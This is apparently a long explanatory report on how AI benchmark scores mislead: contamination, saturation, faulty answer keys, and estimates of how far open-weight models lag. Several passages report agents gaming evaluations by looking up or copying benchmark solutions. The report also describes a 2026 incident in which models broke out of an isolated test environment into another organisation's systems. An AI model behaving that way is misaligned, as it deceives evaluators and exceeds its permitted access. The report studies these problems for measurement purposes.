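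The method's results still depend on which tests are included. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, so a collection with many mathematics tests gives mathematics a large weight that nobody deliberately chose. Many of the scores also come from outside sources that used different scaffolds for different models. Difficulty estimates are poor for the hardest benchmarks, because it is hard to tell how difficult a test is when nearly every model scores close to zero. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

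### When ability is more than one quantity

The formula also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false. On SWE-bench Verified, the coding test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the formula predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found two main dimensions in nearly the same data. One was general ability, and he called the other "Claudiness", meaning strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics.

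This matters most when a model's results cover only some subjects. Suppose a model has an ability of 2 in coding and 1 in vision. The method would place it near 2 given only coding results, near 1 given only vision results, and somewhere in between given a balanced set. A developer can therefore raise its model's position on the common scale by publishing results only for the model's best subjects, and the fit cannot correct for the missing results.

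*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much a single score leaves out. It covers 16 AI systems and 5,896 agent tasks from more than 50 benchmarks. One underlying dimension explained 67.1% of the variance in results between whole benchmarks, but only 32.0% between individual tasks. Part of that drop must be noise, since a single task gives much less information than an average over many. The 67.1% figure is more relevant to indices, and it leaves about a third of the variance unexplained.

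A scale can rank models correctly and still misstate the distances between them. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a similar scale from 4,605 benchmark scores to estimate how fast AI prices were falling for a given level of quality. Leaving out benchmarks with suspected contamination hardly changed the ranking of the models, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new orders. But it shifted the estimated yearly price change by 0.49 log points, two thirds of the original estimate of 0.73. A stable ranking is therefore not enough evidence that such a scale accurately measures the size of a gap or the speed of progress.

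### Unequal practice

Developers also differ in how much they prepare their models for a type of test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call such preparation "training on the test task". This differs from contamination, in which the test's own items leak into the training data. One developer might train a model on thousands of multiple-choice questions, none of them from MMLU, while another uses mostly ordinary text. The first model may score higher on MMLU even if it has no more knowledge of law or history.

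In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt argue that unequal preparation may explain why some families of models seem better than others. They propose training every model on the same task-related examples before comparing them. Hardt later developed this idea into the train-before-test method with Zhang and Dominguez-Olmedo. Changing an index's weights or using a common ability scale cannot correct for unequal preparation, because both start from scores that already include the benefit of practice.

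Giving models equal practice before a test is easiest with open-weight models, since outsiders can train those themselves. To train a closed model, they need the developer's permission or a paid training service. Equal practice is useful for deciding which underlying model or training method is better, but many buyers don't need to know that. If a developer has trained a model extensively to repair software, a customer who wants software repaired benefits from that training and has no reason to adjust the model's score for it.

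### How far open-weight models lag behind

Estimates of the lag between open-weight and closed models can depend heavily on the choice of tests. The lag matters for security as well as for purchasing decisions. If a closed model can carry out cyberattacks, its developer can restrict access to it, but nobody can recall open weights once people have downloaded them. Defenders therefore have roughly the length of the lag to prepare before an open-weight model has the same capability.

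In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis launched alongside version 5 to track models over time. Raschka looked for the first publicly available closed model that had reached an open-weight model's score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was at a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

Other estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind use different tests. Epoch AI calculated an average lag on its general index in the first months of 2026. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of that index built for cybersecurity. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on short hacking tasks and on longer simulated attacks. The 2026 post *How far behind are open models?* compares results on nine public benchmarks with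 those on eight private ones.

| Source | Tests | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General index | 4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity index | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | Longer simulated attacks | 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

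Raschka's estimate of a three-month lag and Barry's of six to seven months are not directly comparable, because Barry's dates from before Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. AISI's results are better evidence that the lag depends on the task, since they come from one model at one time. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as a closed model from February on the short tasks, but only as well as one from the previous November on the longer attacks.

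The longer lag on private benchmarks could mean that open-weight developers prepare more heavily for public tests, or that more public items have leaked into their training data. The private tests could also happen to cover harder skills. The post uses only about 110 data points, which is too few to show which explanation is right.

One advantage of a lag in months over a gap in points is that stretching the scale does not change it, because it depends only on which models score higher. But it moves in jumps, because it is always measured from the release date of a particular closed model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 on the Progress Index and Kimi scored 337, and that 14-point difference made Ergo's lag 84 days longer. The lag also grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days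 behind 29 days later, although its score had not changed.

The definition of an open-weight model can matter just as much. When Artificial Analysis launched version 5 in October, it counted Kimi as open-weight, although the weights were not yet public, and so reported a gap of 12 points. The gap was 26 points for the best models that people could download.

All these estimates use the release dates of public models. Laboratories may reach a given score months earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer. Defenders planning for the spread of hacking tools cannot count on that extra time, so the shorter estimates are safer to plan around.

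## Test questions that leak into training data

Open-weight models seem to lag further behind on private benchmarks than on public ones, and contamination may be part of the reason. A model is contaminated if test items, or close copies of them, appear in its training data or in what it can look up during the test. It may then recall an answer instead of working it out, in which case its score overstates how well it would do on new questions. Most public benchmarks are at risk because developers collect much of their training data from the web, where researchers also publish their tests.

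### How the answers reach a model

The simplest way for test questions to leak is as verbatim copies in the training data. Developers try to filter these out but do not always succeed. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, one of the few models whose developers publish that data. They found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Olmo's developers had reported scores on ZebraLogic and have since fixed the error.

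Paraphrases and translations carry the same answer in different words. Spiesberger and colleagues also looked for training examples that would teach a model to solve a test item even though the text differs. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of problems from the contest site CodeForces. Many of these examples were probably written independently of the benchmarks rather than leaked from them. For instance, one MBPP problem asks for a program that flattens a nested list, a standard exercise that many programmers have solved and posted without seeing MBPP.

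A test question can be private even though its answer is public. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) gives the example of a private genetics test written from published case reports. A model trained on those reports can recall which gene caused which disease without having seen the test. Similarly, if a model's training data runs past the event in a forecasting question, the question tests only recall.

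Developers can also train a model on material that resembles a test, such as thousands of word problems in the same style. No test questions leak, but the model may learn the template instead of the reasoning. Angulo and colleagues cite work in which models did well on newly written word problems but often failed when someone changed the names or numbers or added an irrelevant clause. There is no sharp line between this practice and training on the test task, which can be a legitimate way to improve a model.

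Finally, an agent with web access can find the answers during the test. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) ran three of Perplexity's search agents on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions. For about 3.4% of the questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face that included the answers. Blocking that site lowered accuracy on the affected questions by roughly 15 percentage points, which is only about half a point on the whole test. But Han and colleagues counted copies on that site only, so they will have missed answers on blogs and in papers.

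Exam questions that circulate widely are easier to find. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the agent Tongyi Deep Research on medical benchmarks, whose questions appear on revision sites and forums. On MedMCQA, the agent found both the question and its answer in nearly a quarter of cases, and it answered 97.5% of those correctly. Wang and colleagues estimate that such finds raised scores by up to 4 points, but that figure comes from a set of 149 questions, where 4 points is about six answers.

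Coding agents may not need a search engine to find a benchmark's solutions. In 2025 CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, searched its own logs for agents that had looked up solutions. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o3 twice found a newer version of the software and read how its developers had fixed the problem. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, GPT-5 found the secret string in an online write-up three times. CAISI concluded that successful cheating was fairly rare on most of its benchmarks, but that attempts were much more common.

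Cutting off network access prevents most of this, but may not prevent all of it. Angulo and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which models broke out of an isolated test environment and into another organisation's systems. Accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key or were aiming at the scoring software. The incident shows that isolation can fail, but one case is not enough to estimate how often.

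### A simple model of the inflation

Suppose a model has memorised a share c of a benchmark's items and always gets those right. If its true ability is a, meaning that it would get a share a of new items right, then

observed score = c + (1 − c)a

A model that has memorised a share c = 25% of the test items and has a true ability of a = 60% scores 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 70%. The inflation is c(1 − a), or 10 points. The same leak would add only 2.5 points to the score of a model with an ability of 90%, because that model would have solved most of the leaked items anyway. If both models have memorised the same share, their order stays the same, but the gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 22.5.

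The formula treats every leaked item as a certain success, which is often wrong. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) reports contamination of between 1% and 47% across six multiple-choice benchmarks. Models generally did significantly better on the contaminated items of ARC and HellaSwag, but contamination made little difference on MMLU. A model that saw an item once among trillions of words may have retained nothing useful, or just enough to help, such as the name of a function.

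Leaked items also aren't a random sample. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a near-equivalent in the training data. If a model would have solved those problems anyway, the formula overstates the inflation.

More seriously, a leak can raise scores on items that did not leak. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on copies of half the items in a benchmark, then tested it on both halves and on a different benchmark from a similar field.

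| Benchmark | Copies in training | Score before | Half with copies | Other half | Related benchmark, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about short stories) | Exact | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3% → 27.7% |
| MuSR | Reworked | 66.0% | 87.5% | 87.9% | 28.3% → 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic | Exact | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1% → 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrased | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1% → 49.3% |
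| MBPP | Exact | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3% → 49.2% |
| MBPP | Reworked | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3% → 67.0% |

On MuSR, the model improved as much on the unseen half of the questions as on the half it had seen. The formula cannot represent this because it holds *a* fixed while *c* rises. An auditor who compared leaked with unleaked questions would find no difference and might wrongly conclude that the leak had no effect.

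The pattern is less clear on the other two benchmarks. Paraphrases barely helped on ZebraLogic. Training on reworked MBPP problems also raised the score on another programming test, which looks more like real learning. The training answers included reasoning written by a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, so Olmo may have learned a better method for MuSR rather than anything about its questions. Olmo's score on the benchmark related to MuSR is weak evidence either way, because it was close to chance.

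In a more realistic experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with reworked MuSR items. Three models then scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half of MuSR than the same models trained without those items. Each test item had four near-copies per 10,000 examples, the rate the researchers had estimated for MBPP in Olmo's real training data. But MuSR alone made up 5% of the mix, probably far more than a single benchmark does in most real training runs.

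### Ways of detecting a leak

Developers usually look for text overlap. For GPT-3, OpenAI cut test items into strings of 13 words and searched the training data for each string. A match shows that the text was there, but not always that the question was, since a reading test built on Wikipedia will match Wikipedia itself. Finding no match shows very little. When Spiesberger and colleagues ran published filters on the near-equivalents they had already found, the best filter removed 6.5% of those for CodeForces. All the filters together removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

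Spiesberger and colleagues' own search caught more because it compared meanings. A program turned each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content had similar lists, and a language model then checked the closest matches. This method is expensive, and they could cover only 1% of Olmo's main training data. Outsiders cannot use it when the training data is secret. They can search the web for test items instead, as the 2023 contamination report did for about $900, but finding an item online does not prove that a particular model trained on it.

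A benchmark's creators can put a marker string (or "canary") in every file. This is a long random code that appears nowhere else, so developers can filter out any document that contains it, but this works only if they check for it. If a model can reproduce the code, it was almost certainly trained on a document containing it, although that document may have quoted the code without the questions. A model that cannot reproduce the code may still have been trained on a copy of the benchmark from which someone had removed it.

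Outsiders can also show a model the first half of a test item and ask for the rest. If the model exactly reproduces a long ending that it could not have guessed, that is strong evidence of memorisation, but a short or conventional ending could be a good guess. A failure proves little, because a model can benefit from having seen an item in training even if it cannot recite it. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, point out that the false alarm rate of such methods is unknown.

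Oren and colleagues devised a test that does. The order of the questions in a benchmark file is usually arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the file should have no reason to prefer it. The simplest version of the test works as follows:

1. Join the questions in their published order and calculate the probability that the model gives to the whole text.
2. Shuffle the questions m times and calculate the probability of each new text.
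3. Count the shuffled versions that are more probable than the original, add 1, and divide by m + 1.

The result is a p-value, the chance of the published order ranking at least this high among the shuffled versions if the model had not been trained on the file. If none of 99 shuffled versions gets a higher probability than the original, the p-value is 1/100. With m shuffles, the p-value cannot fall below 1/(m + 1), so very strong evidence would take a very large number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore prefer to split the file into about 50 blocks and shuffle within each one. For each block, they subtract the average log probability of the shuffled versions from that of the original, then use a standard t-test to check whether the average difference across blocks is above zero.

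To measure the test's sensitivity, they trained a small model on Wikipedia text with ten test sets mixed in. The test detected all seven sets that appeared 10 or more times and none of the three that appeared once. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies. They then tested Llama 2, Mistral 7B and two older models on eight public benchmarks and found little sign of verbatim contamination. The clearest exception was Mistral on the easier ARC questions, with a p-value of 0.001, which is borderline given how many combinations of model and benchmark they tried.

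*MEGAVERSE* (2023) reports a much higher rate from the same test, with contamination in almost every small model on several multilingual benchmarks. Some of those results may be false alarms, because XQuAD, one of the benchmarks, keeps questions about the same passage together, and a model could assign that order a higher probability without having been trained on the file. Oren and colleagues guarded against false alarms by including a model trained only on medical papers, whose training data could not have contained the benchmarks.

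The ordering test cannot detect paraphrases or a copy in a different order. It also needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial interfaces do not provide. Like the other methods above, it does not show how many points a leak added to a model's score.

### GSM1k, a rewritten test

The most direct way to measure the effect of leaked questions on a score is to write a new test as similar as possible to the old one and see whether models do worse. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021. People wrote all 1,205 problems in the new test, GSM1k, without help from language models, after seeing three GSM8k examples of the required difficulty.

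Of 2,108 draft problems, 1,419 survived a check in which a second person solved the problem independently, and 1,375 also passed a general quality review. The researchers then dropped more to match the size of the answers in GSM8k. They checked the likeness of the two tests in three ways:

- People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
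- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones.
- Two models trained on data from before GSM8k existed did about equally well on both tests.

The worst-affected models scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. Under the simple formula, a model that fell from 58% to 50% would have memorised 16% of GSM8k. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k at almost every size, while the leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8k's text tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. This suggests that memorisation is one cause, though there may be others, such as training on similar problems.

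Even the affected models could do the mathematics. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Zhang, Da and colleagues thought it unlikely that the company had cleaned the data for that model alone. They suspected that a strong enough model can solve new problems of this kind whether or not it has seen the old ones. In the formula, the inflation c(1 − a) approaches zero as a approaches 1. By 2024 the best models scored above 95% on GSM8k, so their small drops did not show that contamination would have as little effect on their scores on a harder test.

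### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software repairs, in August 2024. Many tests in the original SWE-bench of 2023 rejected correct repairs, so OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept the best. Developers ran the new version in different ways, but nearly all quoted their scores on it. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised others to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and memorised solutions as the reasons.

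The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that the task never mentioned. One task required a function with the name "get_annotation", so a repair that used any other name failed.
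- In 18.8%, the tests checked extra work. One original repair had fixed three problems, and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 difficult tasks, so that is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%. A model that failed those 82 and solved everything else would score about 84%, only 3 points above the best result at the time.

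Such faults give an advantage to a model that has memorised the original repair, because it can supply the unstated details. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required an unspecified parameter called "edit_only". In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django, the software in question, had introduced this parameter in about version 4.1, and inferred that hidden tests would check for it.

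OpenAI then tested how much GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorised. It gave GPT-5 each task with its official solution and let it question the three models for up to 15 turns. Other models judged how much the answers revealed and whether GPT-5 had given too much away. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or solutions. Gemini reproduced parts of a task's description and the exact fix when given only the task's identification number, and Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

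This is strong evidence that all these models had seen some of the tasks. It does not show how much their scores rose as a result, because OpenAI published striking examples rather than the share of tasks each model remembered. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that OpenAI might also have a strategic interest, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better. But OpenAI also published evidence that its own model had seen some of the tasks.

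OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Models questioned in the same way reproduced much less of it, and none gave a complete official solution. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months by the time OpenAI audited it too. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that an automated review had found 200 broken tasks (27.4%) and human engineers had found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

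A top score of 80.3% is suspiciously high for a test with so many broken tasks. Some faults make a task easier because its tests accept an incomplete repair. Engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. In about another quarter of the benchmark, a correct repair could fail. Models must have passed some of those tasks by guessing the usual name for something, remembering the solution or finding it. According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

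Developers still quote both benchmarks, sometimes with warnings. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) found footnotes about memorisation in the launch announcements for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Ganhotra also criticises OpenAI for not publishing its verdict on each task, so others can't recalculate scores using only the sound tasks.

### New questions and secret questions

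One remedy is to keep replacing the questions. LiveBench regularly adds questions from recent material such as competitions and news articles. LiveCodeBench collects programming problems along with their release dates, so an evaluator can use only those released after a model's training cutoff.

Using only recent questions makes scores harder to compare over time. If this month's questions are harder than last month's, a lower score does not mean a worse model, so the evaluator has to run the older models again. The test also has fewer questions, and with 100 problems, the standard error of a score can be as high as 5 percentage points. The evaluator must also trust the developer's statement of when the training data ends, and even a new contest problem may closely resemble an old one. An agent with web access can find the answers as soon as someone posts them.

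The other main remedy is a held-out test, whose items are kept secret. Angulo and colleagues argue that this closes only one of the routes, the leak of the items themselves, whether verbatim or reworded. Models can still be trained on public source material or on similar questions, and the answer to a secret item may still be online.

Secret items are also hard to check. OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-bench Pro because it could inspect the public tasks. A secret test with as many faults could keep producing plausible scores for years. The problem is worse if the test belongs to a company that sells models. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI reported a score of 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on an internal coding benchmark but gave no results for rival models and did not explain how it had vetted the tasks.

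Unpublished test questions do not stay entirely secret, because an evaluator normally has to send every question to the developer's servers to test a commercial model. Zhang, Da and colleagues had to do this with GSM1k. They believed that developers do not usually train on such data, but they kept a few finished problems back in case the rest leaked. They also promised to publish the whole test by June 2025 so that others could check it.

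A neutral host could reduce both problems. In July 2026, NIST (2026) announced the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), in which organisations contribute unpublished data and a task, developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests them in a closed environment. If the models run inside that environment, developers never need to receive the questions. NIST publishes the scores with measures of their uncertainty. DARPA's speech contests of the 1980s were similar, with a referee and unseen recordings.

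AITE is still very small. It began with three tests and results from one model, and NIST hopes to expand it to hundreds of tasks, according to its road map (NIST, 2026). These tests cover image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so they cannot replace a general coding or reasoning benchmark. NIST warns in its *FAQs* against expecting similar results on new data or tasks. Developers can also decline to take part, and outsiders have to trust NIST and the data's owners to find mistakes in the answer keys.

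### Levels and rankings

Contamination can make a score too high without changing which model comes first. Hardt's argument that rankings are more stable than scores rests largely on the ImageNet replications, in which every model did worse on new images but the order barely changed. Zhu's price study supports the same conclusion for language models, since leaving out benchmarks with suspected contamination hardly changed the ranking.

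But language models, unlike those image classifiers, do not share a training set, so one may have memorised much more of a test than another. Suppose that, without memorisation, model A would score 60% and model B 65%. If B has memorised nothing, A matches B's score by memorising 12.5% of the items, and leads by 70% to 65% if it has memorised 25%.

GSM1k showed that such differences occur in practice. Its design followed the ImageNet replications, but on GSM1k some families of models lost several points and others lost none. Zhang, Da and colleagues tested lesser-known models from near the top of Hugging Face's leaderboard, and many did substantially worse on the new problems. A lead of a few points on GSM8k was therefore poor evidence that one of these models was better at school mathematics than a model from another family, though drops of this size could not explain a lead of 30 points.

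Leading models' scores are often close enough for contamination to change their ranking. The 31 almost impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved account for 6.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, and the top thirty entries on the public leaderboard were within 8.8 points of each other. The ranking may still have been correct if rival models solved the same tasks in the same way. OpenAI did not publish the rivals' results on those 31 tasks, so nobody outside the company can tell from its audit whether the ranking was affected.

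## Harder benchmarks and what they measure

A benchmark can stop being useful even if none of its questions leak. Once the best models answer nearly everything correctly, the differences between their scores are no larger than chance variation, and mistakes in the answer key account for many of the points they still lose. If all the errors that Gema and colleagues estimated in MMLU were wrong keys, a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 93.5%. When a benchmark is saturated, developers stop quoting it, researchers write a harder one, and developers start working to raise their scores on the new one.

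*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 benchmarks from leading developers' technical reports and found nearly half saturated. Older tests were saturated more often, and tests written by experts lasted longer than crowdsourced ones. Keeping the questions secret did not help prevent saturation, so leaks were probably not the main reason scores rose.

| Benchmark | Released | Task | Early scores | A later score |
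|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | September 2020 | Multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects | 43.9% (GPT-3) | About 88% (mid-2024) |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | Graduate-level science questions | About 39% (GPT-4) | 91.9% (Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | Expert questions in many academic fields | Under 10% | 37.5% (Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025) |
| FrontierMath | November 2024 | New problems written by mathematicians | Under 2% | 40.3% (GPT-5.2, December 2025, without the hardest tier) |
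| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | Inferring the rule behind coloured grids | 0% (GPT-3) | 75.7% (o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Harder puzzles of the same kind | Single digits | 54.2% (GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025) |

The last column shows how fast scores rose, but it is out of date for current models. By September 2026 Artificial Analysis had dropped GPQA Diamond because it was saturated. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) note in *TheoPhysEval* that AI agents have also solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. A FrontierMath score from 2025 is therefore a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

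### How test writers create difficulty

One approach is to ask experts for questions that outsiders cannot answer. On GPQA, specialists in the right field got about 65% of the questions right, while skilled people from other fields got 34%, even with web access and more than half an hour per question. FrontierMath's problems can take a specialist hours or days, but each has an answer that a program can check.

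FrontierMath also shows that scores can be as difficult to compare on a hard test as on an easy one. OpenAI paid for most of the problems and had access to them, apart from a held-out set. In December 2024 it announced a score of about 25% for o3. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, measured about 10% for the version that OpenAI released the following April. The two tests differed in model version, computing budget and set of problems.

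The puzzles in ARC-AGI require no expertise. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles in the first version easy, but they were difficult for models because each puzzle uses a different rule, so knowing a lot of facts does not help.

A third approach is to collect many questions and discard those that current models can answer. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) did this for *Humanity's Last Exam*. Writers competed for a prize fund of $500,000 and had to submit questions that a panel of leading models got wrong. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 produced questions that the models failed, and these went on to human reviewers. This selection partly explains the low scores at launch. The panel's models scored above zero mainly because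 they sometimes gave a different answer on a second try.

Filtering also favours models that were not on the panel. Suppose models A and B answer 100 questions:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 45 | 15 |
| A wrong | 15 | 25 |

Suppose models A and B each answer 60 of a test's 100 questions correctly. If the test's creators then remove every question that A answered correctly, A scores zero on the remaining 40, while B, which gets 15 of them right, scores 37.5%. Humanity's Last Exam screened its questions against a panel of models that included OpenAI's o1 but not DeepSeek's R1. Both models scored about 9% when the benchmark came out, and this tie probably made o1 look weaker than it was.

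### Why the hardest questions have the most wrong keys

A model that answers correctly will usually fail a question with a wrong key. A filter that keeps the questions models fail therefore keeps nearly all the faulty ones. Suppose a share e of the submitted questions have wrong keys, the filtering model solves a share s of the sound ones, and it never happens to give the wrong answer in a faulty key. After filtering, the share of faulty questions is

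e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − s))

The same number of careless mistakes does far more damage to a filtered test when the filtering model is strong. If 5% of the original questions are faulty and the model solves half of the sound ones, 10% of the filtered test is faulty. That share rises to 34% if the model solves 90% of the sound questions, and to 72% if it solves 98%.

In 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used one of its agents and independent experts to check the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* quotes its finding that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted 29% of the official answers. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that research supported about half of the answers and that the remaining fifth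 depended on interpretation.

FutureHouse blamed how the exam's creators chose questions. Writers had an incentive to find questions that models got wrong, while reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully, as The Decoder reports in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The contradicted answers make up less than 4% of the exam's 2,500 questions, but FutureHouse did not check the other subjects. Published papers can also be wrong, so a contradiction in the literature does not prove the answer wrong. A separate review of a health-focused subset found that experts disagreed with 18% or 25% of the answers, depending on how disagreements were counted.

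In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists check six benchmarks in their own subfields for wrong answer keys, missing assumptions and correct answers that the grading software had rejected. The table gives average accuracy before and after the corrections on four of the six.

| Benchmark | Questions | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
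|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 39.5% → 87.6% | 26.5% → 90.2% | 46.5% → 89.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 202 → 116 | 47.0% → 75.7% | 47.3% → 78.7% | 41.0% → 64.9% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 53.5% → 85.2% | 61.0% → 87.2% | 50.5% → 78.1% |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 28.6% → 78.2% | 32.3% → 87.5% | 17.7% → 54.6% |

On PHYBench, Gemini's 20-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol disappeared. Most of the grading errors came from a program that compares the form of two expressions. For the tension in a rope, GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6) and the answer key had √6P/18. The program gave no credit, although the two expressions are equal.

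Some of the corrected scores are less trustworthy than others. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 96 right answers out of 202 before the audit and 91 out of 116 afterwards, so its score rose because the auditors removed 86 questions. For this benchmark and PHYBench, they reviewed only questions GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. Any faulty question it had passed at least once stayed in, which raises its corrected score and may favour it over the other two models.

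CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, gives better evidence because the auditors kept 49 of its 50 questions, 29 of them after repairs. On CritPt, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on 56 of the 70 problems in their original wording. Even if it had failed the other 14, it would have scored 66% overall, twice the published figure. But CritPt's official answers are secret, so the auditors had to derive their own, and outsiders cannot tell which answer is right when the two differ.

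### Research problems that nobody has published

For TheoPhysEval, Chandra and colleagues asked specialists in theoretical physics for the hardest problems they could supply whose answers were unpublished, easy to check and difficult to guess. They did not filter out problems that AI agents could solve, because they wanted a representative set. Many contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it, for instance from five dimensions to four. A leading expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, while a physicist from a neighbouring specialty would need much longer.

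The same formula can be written in many ways, so Chandra and colleagues supplied values for the physical quantities and asked for numerical answers. Each agent attempted all 50 problems once with web search and once without.

| Model and scaffold | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Antigravity | 34 | 31 |
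| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Codex | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3, Claude Code | 21 | 26 |

Astra failed only one problem, which no other agent solved either. The problem asks for an equation that would produce a given curve, and it uses some terms beyond their usual meaning. Chandra and colleagues at first thought that Astra had got several more wrong, but when the contributors rechecked, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. In every such case, Astra's answer matched the corrected one.

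Comparing an answer key with a strong model's answers is now an easy way to find mistakes in the key, but it misses any error that the model and the expert share. Some contributors used AI tools to work out their solutions, which makes shared errors more likely.

The best agent had nearly saturated TheoPhysEval before the benchmark was published. Astra's lead over Opus 5.5 with web search comes from three problems, and the paired 95% interval for the gap runs from −0.6 to 12.6 percentage points. A representative test can show that models have mastered a kind of work, but may then be too easy to rank the best of them. Filtering out the solved problems would separate the models again, but would also make the set less typical of physics and more vulnerable to errors in the answer key.

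### Longer tasks and METR's time horizon

Test creators can also make tasks longer. METR's time horizon combines results on tasks of different lengths into a single figure. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) explains how the measure worked in March 2026, when METR had about 230 tasks, mostly in software.

1. Skilled people attempt a task under timed conditions, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If nobody has tried or finished the task, a researcher estimates the time.
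2. An AI agent attempts each task, typically eight times, and each attempt passes or fails.
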